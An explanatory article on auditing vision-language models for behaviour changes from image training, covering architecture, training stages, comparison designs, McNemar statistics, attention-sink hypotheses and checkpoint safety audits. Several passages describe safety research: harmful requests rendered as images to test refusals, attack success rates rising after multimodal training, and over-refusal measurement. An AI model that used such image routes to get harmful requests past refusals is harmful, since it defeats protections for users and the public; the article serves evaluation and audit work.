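# Auditing vision-language models for behavioural changes introduced by multimodal training

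## How a language model is trained to take images, and what an audit can compare

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually make one by training a finished language model further on images paired with text. This training can also change how the model responds to text-only requests, for better or worse. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its largest vision-language model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models do better on spatial questions posed in plain text than the language models they were built from. However, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, found that converted models got worse at following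 exact output rules, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found that a converted model gave harmful answers more often.

Auditors look for behavioural changes from multimodal training by comparing a model with a closely related model, or with itself under two conditions. The comparisons they can make depend on how the developer built the model and how much of it they have released.

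### One image and one question, step by step

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A projector (also called a merger or an adapter) converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for text. The language model itself, called the language backbone, then processes the image and text together.

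When a model is given a photograph of a dog on grass and the question "What animal is this?", the software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The encoder and projector turn the photograph into a series of vectors, each the same length as an embedding. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step in LLaVA-More, which joins a standard image encoder to an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The software puts the image vectors and the text vectors end to end in one sequence, where the image fills 575 positions and the question perhaps a dozen. At each layer of the backbone, every position can draw on the positions before it, so the words of the question pick up information from the image ahead of them. The backbone then produces the answer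 one token at a time.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole process as one probability:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the question, a is the answer, Z is the sequence of projected image vectors, emb(q) is the embeddings of the question, and f is the language backbone. The semicolon means "joined end to end". The backbone processes the vectors in Z "exactly as if they were token embeddings". Without Z, the formula describes an ordinary language model answering a typed question.

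Some design differences matter to an auditor. In Qwen3-VL, the projector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, and extra projectors add information from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the backbone. The number of visual tokens grows with the image's size. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL blank square canvases of 256, 512 and 1,536 pixels a side, which became 64, 256 and 2,304 visual tokens, or one for every 32-by-32-pixel square. A blank image can therefore add over two thousand positions to a one-line question. In its first Llama vision models, Meta (2024) instead added cross-attention layers, which feed the encoder's output into the language model and leave the text sequence unchanged.

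### Which parts each training stage updates

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers can freeze part of the model, holding its weights fixed while they train the rest.

The Qwen team describes four stages of pre-training for Qwen3-VL. In the first, called alignment, it trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. In the other three, it trained the encoder, projector and backbone together, first on about a trillion tokens, then on another trillion with longer inputs, and then on 100 billion with very long inputs. In post-training, the team first fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million example conversations, a third of them text only. It then trained the backbone to imitate stronger teacher models, using only text. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on both text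 and image tasks, in which the model generates answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Other developers follow a similar order with variations. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes starting from the text-only Qwen3-8B, training the projector alone and then unfreezing all the weights. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that was adapted in two stages while the language model stayed frozen. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's developers went straight from encoder pre-training to updating all three parts.

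An auditor can tell from the training recipe which stages could have changed the model's behaviour. A projector-only stage leaves the backbone's weights fixed, so it cannot change how the backbone responds to typed text. Because Qwen3-VL's first stage is projector-only, any such change came from the second stage or later.

Qwen3-VL's pipeline contains a good deal of text-only training, including a stage of text-only imitation, so a gap between Qwen3-8B and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reflects that training as well as the images. Choi and colleagues control for this with a version of the language model that received further training on text alone.

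An audit also has to choose a text-only reference model, the language model that stands for "before". *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) compares vision-language models built on base models, which have only learned to continue text, with others built on instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow instructions and often to refuse some of them. Suppose a developer starts from a base model and teaches refusal only after the image training. If an audit compares the result with the instruction-tuned version of that base model, the gap partly reflects differences between two separate courses of refusal training, so it is a poor measure of what the images did. Choi and colleagues are careful to call their reference "a comparison point rather than an assumed immediate predecessor".

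### What a frozen backbone guarantees

According to Lee, Kim and colleagues, developers of early vision-language models froze the language model to protect its language skills, but later developers unfroze it because the frozen versions did worse on images. In 2024, Meta still trained the adapter and the image encoder while leaving the language model's weights unchanged to preserve its text-only abilities.

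If multimodal training leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, a text-only prompt produces the same computation as before, and therefore the same answers, given the same system prompt and sampling settings. This guarantee covers only typed text. When the prompt includes an image, the backbone processes vectors that did not occur in its own training.

In a recent example, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues froze both GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and an image encoder, and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. They then ran each benchmark twice, with the images and "blind", without them. On eight tasks that require comparing several images, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 44.5% of the responses with images, compared with 1.7% on the same questions without them. This is probably because training had used only single images. On another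 task, which asks how much light surfaces reflect, the model scored 14.1 points lower with the picture than without it.

The same experiment also produced a change in style that is perhaps more telling. The example answers used for fine-tuning had empty reasoning sections, and the finished system largely stopped reasoning before it answered, even though the language model's weights had not changed. Evidently, a projector can affect how a language model answers as well as supply it with visual information. To restore the reasoning, the researchers had to use reinforcement learning on mathematics problems converted to images.

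One of the study's measurements suggests why behaviour a backbone learned from text might not carry over to images. The study compared the average image vector with the average text vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity was 0.02 on entry to the backbone, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. A refusal mechanism that operates in the early layers would therefore receive image vectors very unlike the text vectors it was trained on. This is an inference, because the study did not measure refusals.

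Some training methods fall between freezing the backbone and updating all of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) applies the additional weights only at image-token positions. A text-only prompt has no such positions, so the model processes it exactly as before. Ordinary LoRA applies the additional weights to every token, so it can change how the model handles text-only prompts.

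### Why a natively multimodal model has no "before"

Some developers do not start from a finished language model. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, define native multimodal models as those trained from scratch on all kinds of input at once, with no pretrained language model or image encoder. Some of these models still have a separate image encoder, while others pass image patches through a single linear layer into the network that handles the text. The researchers trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder. In practice, the label also covers models that took in images from early in their training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied six models adapted from language models and four released as natively multimodal, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B.

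A model that learned language and vision together in the same weights has no text-only original to compare it with. An auditor could train a text-only twin, but that would require a full pre-training run, and the twin still wouldn't be a clean control. In the main data mixture that Shukor and colleagues used, only 10% of the samples were text on its own; the other 90% were captioned images and documents with pictures in them. If the auditor removed only the images, the twin would learn from many captions without the pictures they describe. Replacing those captions with ordinary text would mean that the two models had learned from different text, as well as differing in whether they saw images.

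### Five comparisons and the access they need

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reference model and vision-language model, on typed prompts | Prompts | The model | Outputs of both; weights for a strict version |
| One model with and without an image | Model, typed text | The attachment | Outputs |
| The same content typed and rendered as a picture | Model, wording | The form of the text | Outputs |
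| Successive checkpoints of one training run | Prompts, training recipe | Amount of training | Saved checkpoints |
| Successive releases | Prompts | Whatever the developer changed | Outputs of both releases, or published safety tables |

An auditor can compare a vision-language model with a text-only reference model by sending the same prompts to two hosted services, but differences in hidden system prompts or filters would distort the result. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using published weights. They extract the language backbone from each vision-language model, run it as a standalone language model, and score it against the reference on the same tests. Weights also let an auditor examine a model's internal activity, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite this activity as a few recognisable features.

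Comparing a model's responses with and without an image doesn't require access to its weights, so the method works on closed commercial models. Zhang and colleagues applied it to four of them. They kept the typed text identical to the byte, attached the same blank canvas to every prompt in the image condition, and compared the two responses to each prompt. The evidence for an effect comes from the prompts whose outcome changed. If 12 changed to refusal and 11 changed away from it, chance could explain the difference, but it is not a plausible explanation for 33 against 1. Capability tests need a no-image condition too. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, without any images, where guessing would give about 12%. It scored 56.8% with the images, so most of that score did not depend on vision.

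To compare typed and rendered text, the auditor turns the words into a picture. Li and colleagues tested 472 harmful intentions under every combination of eight image conditions and three kinds of typed query, for about 11,300 test items per model. The image conditions included no image, a blank image, and rendered text in standard, handwritten and poster styles. One of the queries is neutral ("List steps in detail to perform this activity"), so in the rendered conditions the harmful wording reaches the model only through the picture. If the model fails to refuse, it may have read the words and complied, or it may have misread them. The auditor needs a separate reading test to tell which.

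Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in its training, show when a change began. Lee, Kim and colleagues ran their safety tests every 400 steps as they trained the text-only LLaMA-2 Chat 7B to take images. They had access to these checkpoints because they ran the training themselves, whereas outsiders depend on the developer to publish them.

Anyone who can query two successive releases can compare them, and for a customer about to switch versions this may be the only comparison that matters. But it reveals little about what caused a difference, because many things can change between releases. Between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team moved to a new generation of backbone, changed how the model encodes position, added the extra projectors, altered the training objective and overhauled the data. Timing is also a problem with hosted models. Zhang and colleagues report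 that the models they tested gave varying answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, so they collected both sides of every contrast in a single job, which is impossible once a provider has withdrawn the older release.

### The basic measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a response judged harmful, so a lower rate is safer. Refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. A high rate is good when the requests are harmful and bad when they are harmless. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. XSTest, a common test for it, contains questions that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Lee, Kim and colleagues use "refusal rate" only for refusals of safe requests, whereas Li and colleagues use it for both harmful and harmless queries. Li and colleagues also count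 declining a harmless question paired with a harmful picture as over-refusal, though some would not consider that a mistake.

Attack success and refusal rates need not add up to 100%, because a response can also be garbled, off-topic or harmless in substance. With several images attached, GLM-5.2 failed to give a usable answer to nearly half its prompts. A model that fails this often would have a lower attack success rate for reasons unrelated to safety.

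Auditors have to label the responses before they can compare them. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which is how Lee, Kim and colleagues score refusals on XSTest. The usual alternative is a judge model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues use LLaMA-Guard 3, a safety classifier, to decide which responses are harmful. Zhang and colleagues use the classifier that belongs to the HarmBench test set, and Li and colleagues have GPT-4o label each response as a refusal or as compliance. Phrase matching can mislead a comparison of a model before and after multimodal training. If the trained model words its refusals without the stock phrases, the count will fall even though the model refuses as often as before. Judge models also make errors, which cancel out only if they are equally common before and after training.

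### Splitting the total change in two

Let LLM(text) be the refusal rate of the text-only reference model on a set of typed harmful requests. Let VLM(text) be the rate of the vision-language model on the same typed requests, and VLM(text and image) its rate when an image comes with each of them. Then:

VLM(text and image) − LLM(text) = [VLM(text) − LLM(text)] + [VLM(text and image) − VLM(text)]

The left bracket is the text term, the change in how the model treats typed requests. The right bracket is the image term, the change that an attached image makes.

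Suppose the reference model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the vision-language model refuses 80 of the same requests as text alone and 70 when each has an image attached. The text term is −10 and the image term is −10, for a total loss of 20 refusals in 100. An auditor who tested only the vision-language model, with and without images, would find half of this loss. An auditor who compared only the 90 with the 70 would find all of it, but could not tell whether the fault was in the backbone's handling of text or of images.

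The terms can also offset each other. If the last figure were 90 instead of 70, the total would be zero even though the model had changed twice. Changes can also offset each other within a single term. A drop from 90 to 80 may mean that the model stopped refusing ten prompts, or that it stopped refusing twenty and started refusing ten others. Comparing the results prompt by prompt distinguishes these cases.

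If the backbone is frozen, the text term is zero by construction, so the image term equals the entire change. A natively multimodal model has no LLM(text), so its text term is undefined, but anyone with access to the outputs can still measure the image term. The size of the image term depends on the image. The same model may give different figures for a blank canvas, a holiday photograph and a picture of the request itself, so a figure means little unless the auditor reports which image was used.

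The equation holds by definition. Its image term cannot separate the effect of images from the effect of training, because a text-only model cannot take an image and so there is no LLM(text and image) to subtract. When the developer has updated the backbone, the image term combines the effect of unfamiliar vectors with whatever the backbone learned to do when an image is present. To separate the two, an auditor would need a second version of the model, trained on the same data with the backbone frozen, and developers rarely have a reason to make one.

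## Comparing a vision-language model with its text-only original on typed prompts

Choi and colleagues gave the same typed prompts to six open-weight vision-language models and their text-only reference models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In every pair, the vision-language model was worse at following exact output instructions, by 1.8 to 18.7 percentage points, while its scores on two knowledge and comprehension tests fell by at most 2.3 points. Multimodal training probably caused much of the loss, though the controls don't rule out other causes.

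### Extracting the language backbone

To run the language backbone on its own, Choi and colleagues copy its weights out of the published model, rename them to match an ordinary language model of the same family, and save them separately. They keep the vision-language model's input embeddings and its output layer, which converts the backbone's final vectors into a score for each possible next token, because taking these from the reference model would mean testing a hybrid of the two. They confirm that the extracted model gives the same next-token scores as the full vision-language model on a held-out text prompt.

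Extraction lets an auditor run both models in the same testing software with the same settings, which matters because small technical differences can change a model's answers. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on about 25,000 benchmark questions, then reran it with the same setup, with different software, on fewer processors and on older hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong, although the model was the same each time.

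Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues used this method before Choi and colleagues did. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025), they extracted the backbones of three LLaVA models and compared them with the original language models, Vicuna and Mistral, on eight text tasks. The Mistral-based model did worse than Mistral on seven of the eight tasks, while the Vicuna-based models matched or beat Vicuna on most. All three got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and better at CommonsenseQA, which asks questions such as where cars usually travel at high speed. An average over all eight tasks would have hidden these opposite changes. The researchers also looked at 60 CommonsenseQA questions that only the vision-language models had answered correctly, and judged that 60% of them drew on knowledge a picture could convey.

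### Sorting prompts into lost and gained

Choi and colleagues' main test is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing more than a certain number of words. A response passes if it follows every instruction in the prompt. For each pair of models, they sort the prompts into four groups: prompts both models pass, prompts only the reference model passes (lost), prompts only the vision-language model passes (gained), and prompts both fail.

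| Vision-language model | Reference model | Both pass | Lost | Gained | Both fail | Net loss (points) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | 407 | 43 | 33 | 58 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | 394 | 56 | 27 | 64 | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 195 | 83 | 40 | 223 | 7.9 | 15.0 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 294 | 96 | 48 | 103 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
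| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 299 | 91 | 39 | 112 | 9.6 | 20.8 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 317 | 126 | 25 | 73 | 18.7 | 67.6 |

In the Qwen2.5-VL pair, both models passed 299 of the 541 prompts, only the reference model passed another 91, and only the vision-language model passed another 39. The reference model therefore passed 390 prompts (72.1%) and the vision-language model passed 338 (62.5%), a net loss of 52 prompts, or 9.6 percentage points. But the outcome changed on 130 prompts, nearly a quarter of the set, so the models differ more than the net loss shows.

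The net loss also depends on how many prompts the reference model passed. LLaVA-OneVision has a smaller net loss than Molmo2-O, but it lost a slightly larger share of the prompts its reference model passed. It lost 83 of 278 (30%), and Molmo2-O lost 126 of 443 (28%).

Among the lost prompts that Choi and colleagues inspected, one model cut short a 1,200-word essay, and another gave "My answer" where the prompt required the exact phrase "My answer is maybe". Qwen2.5-VL most often broke rules about punctuation, usually by using commas where the prompt forbade them, while LLaVA-OneVision had more trouble with required layouts, such as a set number of sections or bullet points.

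### McNemar's test

Even if two models are equally good at a task, each will pass some prompts that the other fails. McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) compares the number of prompts that only the first model passes with the number that only the second passes, and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It ignores prompts that both models pass or both fail, because they are no evidence that either model is better.

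If the models are equally good, each changed prompt is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a fair coin toss. With 130 changed prompts, the expected number of losses is 65, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that number, is √130 / 2, or 5.7. Qwen2.5-VL had 91 losses, which is 26 more than expected, or 4.56 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance. With b for the number lost and c for the number gained, it is:

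χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (91 − 39)² / (91 + 39) = 2,704 / 130 = 20.8

If the two models were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 20.8 about five times in a million, so chance is not a reasonable explanation for Qwen2.5-VL's loss. For InternVL3.5, the statistic is only 1.3. Chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the model's 1.8-point loss could well be noise. The statistics for the other five models are all well above 3.84.

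The calculation above is an approximation that works well when many prompts change outcome. When fewer than 25 do, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version based on the coin-toss probabilities. Kübler and colleagues always use an exact, one-sided version, which tests only for a decline. The one-sided test is more sensitive to losses, but an auditor who doesn't know in advance whether multimodal training helped or hurt should use the two-sided test.

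The statistic measures how strong the evidence is, so it should appear beside a measure of how large the change is. One option is the ratio b/c, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports as an odds ratio. For Qwen2.5-VL the ratio is 2.3, meaning 2.3 losses for every gain. Another option is a confidence interval for the net loss. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL is about 5.6 to 13.7 points. Treating the two pass rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts would widen it to about 4.0 to 15.2 points.

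The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which store some of the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In one version, 8.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but the overall score stayed the same. In another, 9.0% changed and the score fell by 0.8 points, a drop that was very unlikely to be due to chance according to their test. An auditor who counted only the changed answers would have treated the two versions alike.

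A significant result shows only that two models differ on a set of prompts, not why. Testing many tasks also makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine tasks into one result. Pooling all the losses and gains works best when the decline is spread across tasks, while a test based on the worst single task is better when only one has declined. Fisher's method, which combines the tasks' p-values, falls between the two.

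### Why tasks with strict answer formats lose more

Choi and colleagues call four of their tasks format-sensitive, because a program has to find the answer in a particular form before it can score it. Besides IFEval, these are GSM8K; GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions; and EQ-Bench, which has the model rate the emotions of characters in a dialogue and give its ratings in a fixed block. For comparison, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The changes from reference model to vision-language model, in points, were:

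| Vision-language model | MMLU | BoolQ | IFEval | EQ-Bench | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | +3.0 | +7.6 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | +1.6 | +6.0 | −5.4 | −2.4 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −2.3 | +0.1 | −7.9 | −8.6 | −11.9 | −8.4 |
| InternVL3 | +3.0 | +4.5 | −8.9 | −10.3 | −12.5 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −2.1 | −1.2 | −9.6 | −11.2 | −14.3 | −9.8 |
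| Molmo2-O | 0.0 | −1.5 | −18.7 | −64.6 | −42.7 | −19.7 |

Under a strict scoring rule, a model gets no credit for a correct answer that leaves out the required phrase, so a small change in wording can count as a complete failure. On MMLU and BoolQ, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A model could therefore become much worse at presenting its answers without scoring lower on either test.

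The pattern may therefore reflect how the tests are scored more than any difference between knowledge and instruction-following. Choi and colleagues reply that GPQA-Diamond is also multiple choice, yet three of the models lost between 7.1 and 9.8 points on it. But the models had to write out their reasoning before answering GPQA-Diamond, which they didn't have to do for MMLU. The paper's results on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, are better evidence. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 gained 14.2 and 21.4 points on MBPP, where the model writes a program and the software runs it, so having to write an answer evidently doesn't by itself cause a loss.

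The losses on GSM8K may also go beyond formatting. Choi and colleagues scored it with a "flexible" setting, which accepts more ways of presenting the final answer, and Qwen2.5-VL still lost 14.3 points. Some of that is probably a real decline in mathematical reasoning, which would fit what Ratzlaff and colleagues found in the LLaVA models. To separate formatting errors from reasoning errors, an auditor could have people read the answers newly marked wrong and count how many reach the right number in the wrong form.

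The 19.7-point loss for Molmo2-O on GPQA-Diamond comes from comparing the vision-language model's score with a published score for Olmo-3. When Choi and colleagues ran Olmo-3 themselves under the same conditions, the loss was 10.6 points, so nearly half of the apparent loss came from a difference in how the scores were measured.

### Whether further training of any kind would do the same

The main confound is that any further training, even on text alone, might make a model worse at following exact instructions.

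To test this, Choi and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a text-only model from the same family that Alibaba trained further to handle very long inputs. The reference model for both is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On IFEval, the long-input model matched the reference, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 9.6 points. On GSM8K, the long-input model gained 5.5 points, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3. Both models lost points on EQ-Bench and GPQA-Diamond, but the long-input model lost fewer (2.2 against 11.2 on EQ-Bench, and 4.0 against 9.8 on GPQA-Diamond).

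Further training on text can therefore cause some loss, but in this case it caused much less. The comparison is limited because the two models did not receive equal amounts of training. Choi and colleagues measured how far some of the attention weights had moved from the reference model, and those in Qwen2.5-VL had typically moved about four times as far. The larger loss might partly reflect the amount of training rather than the type of data.

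Choi and colleagues also added random noise to the reference model's weights, moving them as far from their original values as Qwen2.5-VL's had moved. The reference model's IFEval score fell from 72.1% to 10.7%, whereas Qwen2.5-VL had lost only 9.6 points, so the damage depends on more than how far the weights move. However, this doesn't show that text-only training of the same length would have been harmless.

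Their matched experiment controls for the amount of training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on images with text and another on Tülu, a collection of text-only instructions and answers, using the same batch size, learning rate and number of training steps for both.

| Training steps | IFEval after image training | IFEval after text-only training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 53.1 |
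| 3,000 | 34.2 | 55.3 |
| 5,000 | 39.7 | 54.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.6 | 55.8 |

After 10,000 steps, the image-trained copy had lost 16.3 points and the text-trained copy 4.1. Most of the loss came within the first thousand steps, and the image-trained copy later recovered some of it. An auditor who tested only the final checkpoint would miss how low the score had fallen.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that image training does more harm than text training, but the two copies also learned from different conversations. Tülu's text might be better practice for following instructions. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, found no explicit instructions about output format in LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset from the LLaVA family. Thousands of training steps on examples without such instructions may make a model worse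 at following them, whether or not the examples include pictures.

Shiono and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes. They took 5,000 photographs and had GPT-4V write a caption for each, then had GPT-4 write questions and answers. From these they made four training sets, using either the photographs or only the captions, each with and without instructions about output format. They used the sets to train models built on Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

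Instruction-following was tested on classification tasks with altered labels. A model might have to label a favourable film review "positive" in one version, "foo" in another and "negative" in a third. A model that uses the usual labels regardless of the instructions will do well in the first version and badly in the third. When Llama 2-Chat was the backbone, every trained model did worse than the original except the one trained on captions with format instructions. Text-only training therefore did harm without format instructions, and image training did harm even with them. In general, models trained with format instructions followed instructions better than those trained without them. This suggests that both the images and the content of the training data matter, and that developers can reduce the loss by changing the data.

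The test also penalises long answers. If the correct label is "positive" and the model answers "the movie review is positive", it scores 0.4 out of 1. A model that had only become wordier would therefore appear to have become worse at following instructions.

### When the reference model is not the true predecessor

In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, Choi and colleagues knew which model they had started from. For the six released pairs, the developer may have started from a model other than the text-only reference, so the measured loss can include the effects of differences in instruction training.

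The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 27.5 points higher on GSM8K than its reference model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 13.9 points higher than Qwen3-4B. Training on images alone is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic so much. Differences in the text training, or in how the models respond to the test's settings, are more plausible explanations.

The developer's training method also matters. Ovis2-8B, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL all have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their reference model, but Ovis2-8B lost 17.9 points on IFEval, about twice as much as each of the others. An audit of a released model can therefore show that it follows instructions less well than a text-only alternative, which is useful to someone choosing between the two. Determining how much of the gap the images caused requires a controlled training run.

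### The attention-sink explanation

Choi and colleagues propose that image training damages a feature of the language model called an attention sink. Each layer of the backbone has several attention heads, which control how much information each position in the text receives from the positions before it. A head compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each available position, then turns the results into weights that add up to 1. In many language models, the heads put most of this weight on one position near the beginning, even though it holds little useful information. This position, the sink, takes up attention that would otherwise spread over irrelevant words.

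They measure the sink with a quantity they call Sink Strength:

S = median of log(a / (1 − a))

Here a is the share of attention that a head gives to its most-attended position, the sink. The median is over heads, text positions and roughly the last ten layers. S is 0 if a typical head gives half its attention to the sink. It is 2.36 for Qwen3-8B (91% of the attention), 1.18 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (76%) and 0.24 for Olmo-3 (56%). The measurement takes about eight seconds and needs only the original language model and 15 short prompts, so a developer can make it before any image training.

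In the proposed mechanism, image training slightly changes the weights that turn vectors into queries and keys. The vector at the sink position contains a few extremely large numbers, and the model multiplies it by these weights, so a small change in the weights can greatly change the attention the sink receives. Some models, including Qwen3-8B, remove this effect by rescaling the query and key vectors in each head to a standard size. Qwen2.5 has no such step. Olmo-3 rescales across all the heads in a layer together, so a head with small vectors still has small vectors afterwards.

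Choi and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. Let G be the sink's original lead, measured as log(a / (1 − a)), let B be the largest change that training makes in the sink's score relative to any other position, and let a′ be the sink's share afterwards. Then:

1 − a′ ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(G − B))

For Qwen3-VL, the median values are G = 2.36 and B = 2.06. With these medians, the formula roughly limits the attention that goes to positions other than the first to about 43%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the medians are 1.18 and 5.01, and the limit is 98%, which allows the sink to disappear almost entirely. Their measurements agree with these limits. In the later layers, Qwen3-VL gives at least 70% of its attention to the first position and Qwen2.5-VL gives 3%.

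Across the six pairs, the rank correlation between Sink Strength and the change in IFEval score is 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orderings. But six pairs are very few, and they have only four different values of Sink Strength because two reference models appear twice. Both models with the strongest sinks are built around Qwen3-8B, so Sink Strength could be a proxy for some other property of that generation of models. In a larger set of 17 pairs, the correlation was 0.88, but 13 of those pairs also come from the Qwen family, and every pair with a Sink Strength above 2 has Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B as its reference.

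Other results count against the idea that a weaker sink directly causes the failures. InternVL3 gives almost no attention to the first position and LLaVA-OneVision gives it half, yet their losses on IFEval are only a point apart. Within each model, the sink is about equally strong on the prompts it passes and the prompts it fails. In the matched experiment, the image-trained copy lost 23 points on IFEval in the first thousand steps while its Sink Strength rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Its score then partly recovered as the sink weakened.

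When Choi and colleagues also disabled the largest scaling values around attention in Qwen3-VL, its IFEval score fell by 44 points. This shows that the model depends on those values, but it doesn't show that image training does harm by disturbing them. A better test, which the researchers leave to future work, would be to train Qwen3 on images with query and key rescaling switched off and see whether its performance losses grow. For now, Sink Strength can be used to rank candidate language models by risk with little compute, and the explanation behind it is a reasonable hypothesis.

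### Attempts to recover the lost ability

If multimodal training has damaged the backbone, mixing some of the original language model's weights back in might repair it. Ratzlaff and colleagues found that mixing in a small share of Mistral's weights recovered most of the lost performance in their Mistral-based LLaVA model and improved three of its five scores on visual tasks. Choi and colleagues tried seven ways of merging Qwen2.5-VL with its reference model, but none restored its IFEval score. The results may differ because Ratzlaff and colleagues used the language model that LLaVA came from, whereas Qwen2.5-VL's reference may not be its direct ancestor. The studies also used different tests, and most of those in the earlier study did not check the format of a written answer.

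Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUDISTILL*, tested whether a better choice of training data would prevent the loss. They took nanoVLM, a vision-language model with 460 million parameters, and trained it further on 17 sets of questions about images. Its average score on three text-only tests of school science and everyday reasoning fell from 0.444 to 0.382. When they repeated the training with only the eight sets that depend most on language and knowledge, leaving out those about documents and charts, the score still fell to 0.384.

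All eight of those sets paired every question with an image, so the experiment doesn't show that adding plain text would fail. It also started from a model that already took images, so it measures the effect of more multimodal training, not of the original conversion. The losses were on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests, where the larger models in Choi and colleagues' study mostly kept their scores. nanoVLM's small size may be one reason for the difference.

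Using the original language model as a teacher did work. In this method, called distillation, the vision-language model learns to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher had never learned to read images, so Irawan and colleagues let it use the attention keys and values that the vision-language model had computed from the picture. When they used the teacher only on the eight language-heavy sets, the text-only score returned to 0.444. The average on document and text-reading tasks fell to 0.557, compared with 0.592 after the same training without a teacher, so the model regained part of its language ability but became worse at reading. They ran each version only once, on one small model, and do not know whether the result would hold for larger ones.

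## Measuring safety at successive points of multimodal training

By testing saved checkpoints, a developer can find out when a model began to lose its safety training and how much it lost. Lee, Kim and colleagues published the standard example of this audit in October 2024. They trained LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a text-only model that already refused most harmful requests, to accept images and tested it every 400 steps. Its attack success rate on typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, even though they had removed unsafe text and images from the training data.

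The experiment is good evidence that this model became less safe during multimodal training, but weaker evidence that the images were responsible. Later work on newer models has mostly examined other stages of training.

### The training run

Lee and colleagues followed the recipe of LLaVA v1.5, an early open vision-language model. In the first stage, they trained only the projector. In the second, they froze the image encoder and trained the backbone and projector together for about 10,000 steps, with 64 examples per step. Only the second stage could change how the model answers typed prompts.

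Before training, they ran the safety classifier LLaMA-Guard 3 on every question and answer in the data, and a separate detector on the images to find sexual or otherwise unsuitable ones. They dropped any example that either program flagged.

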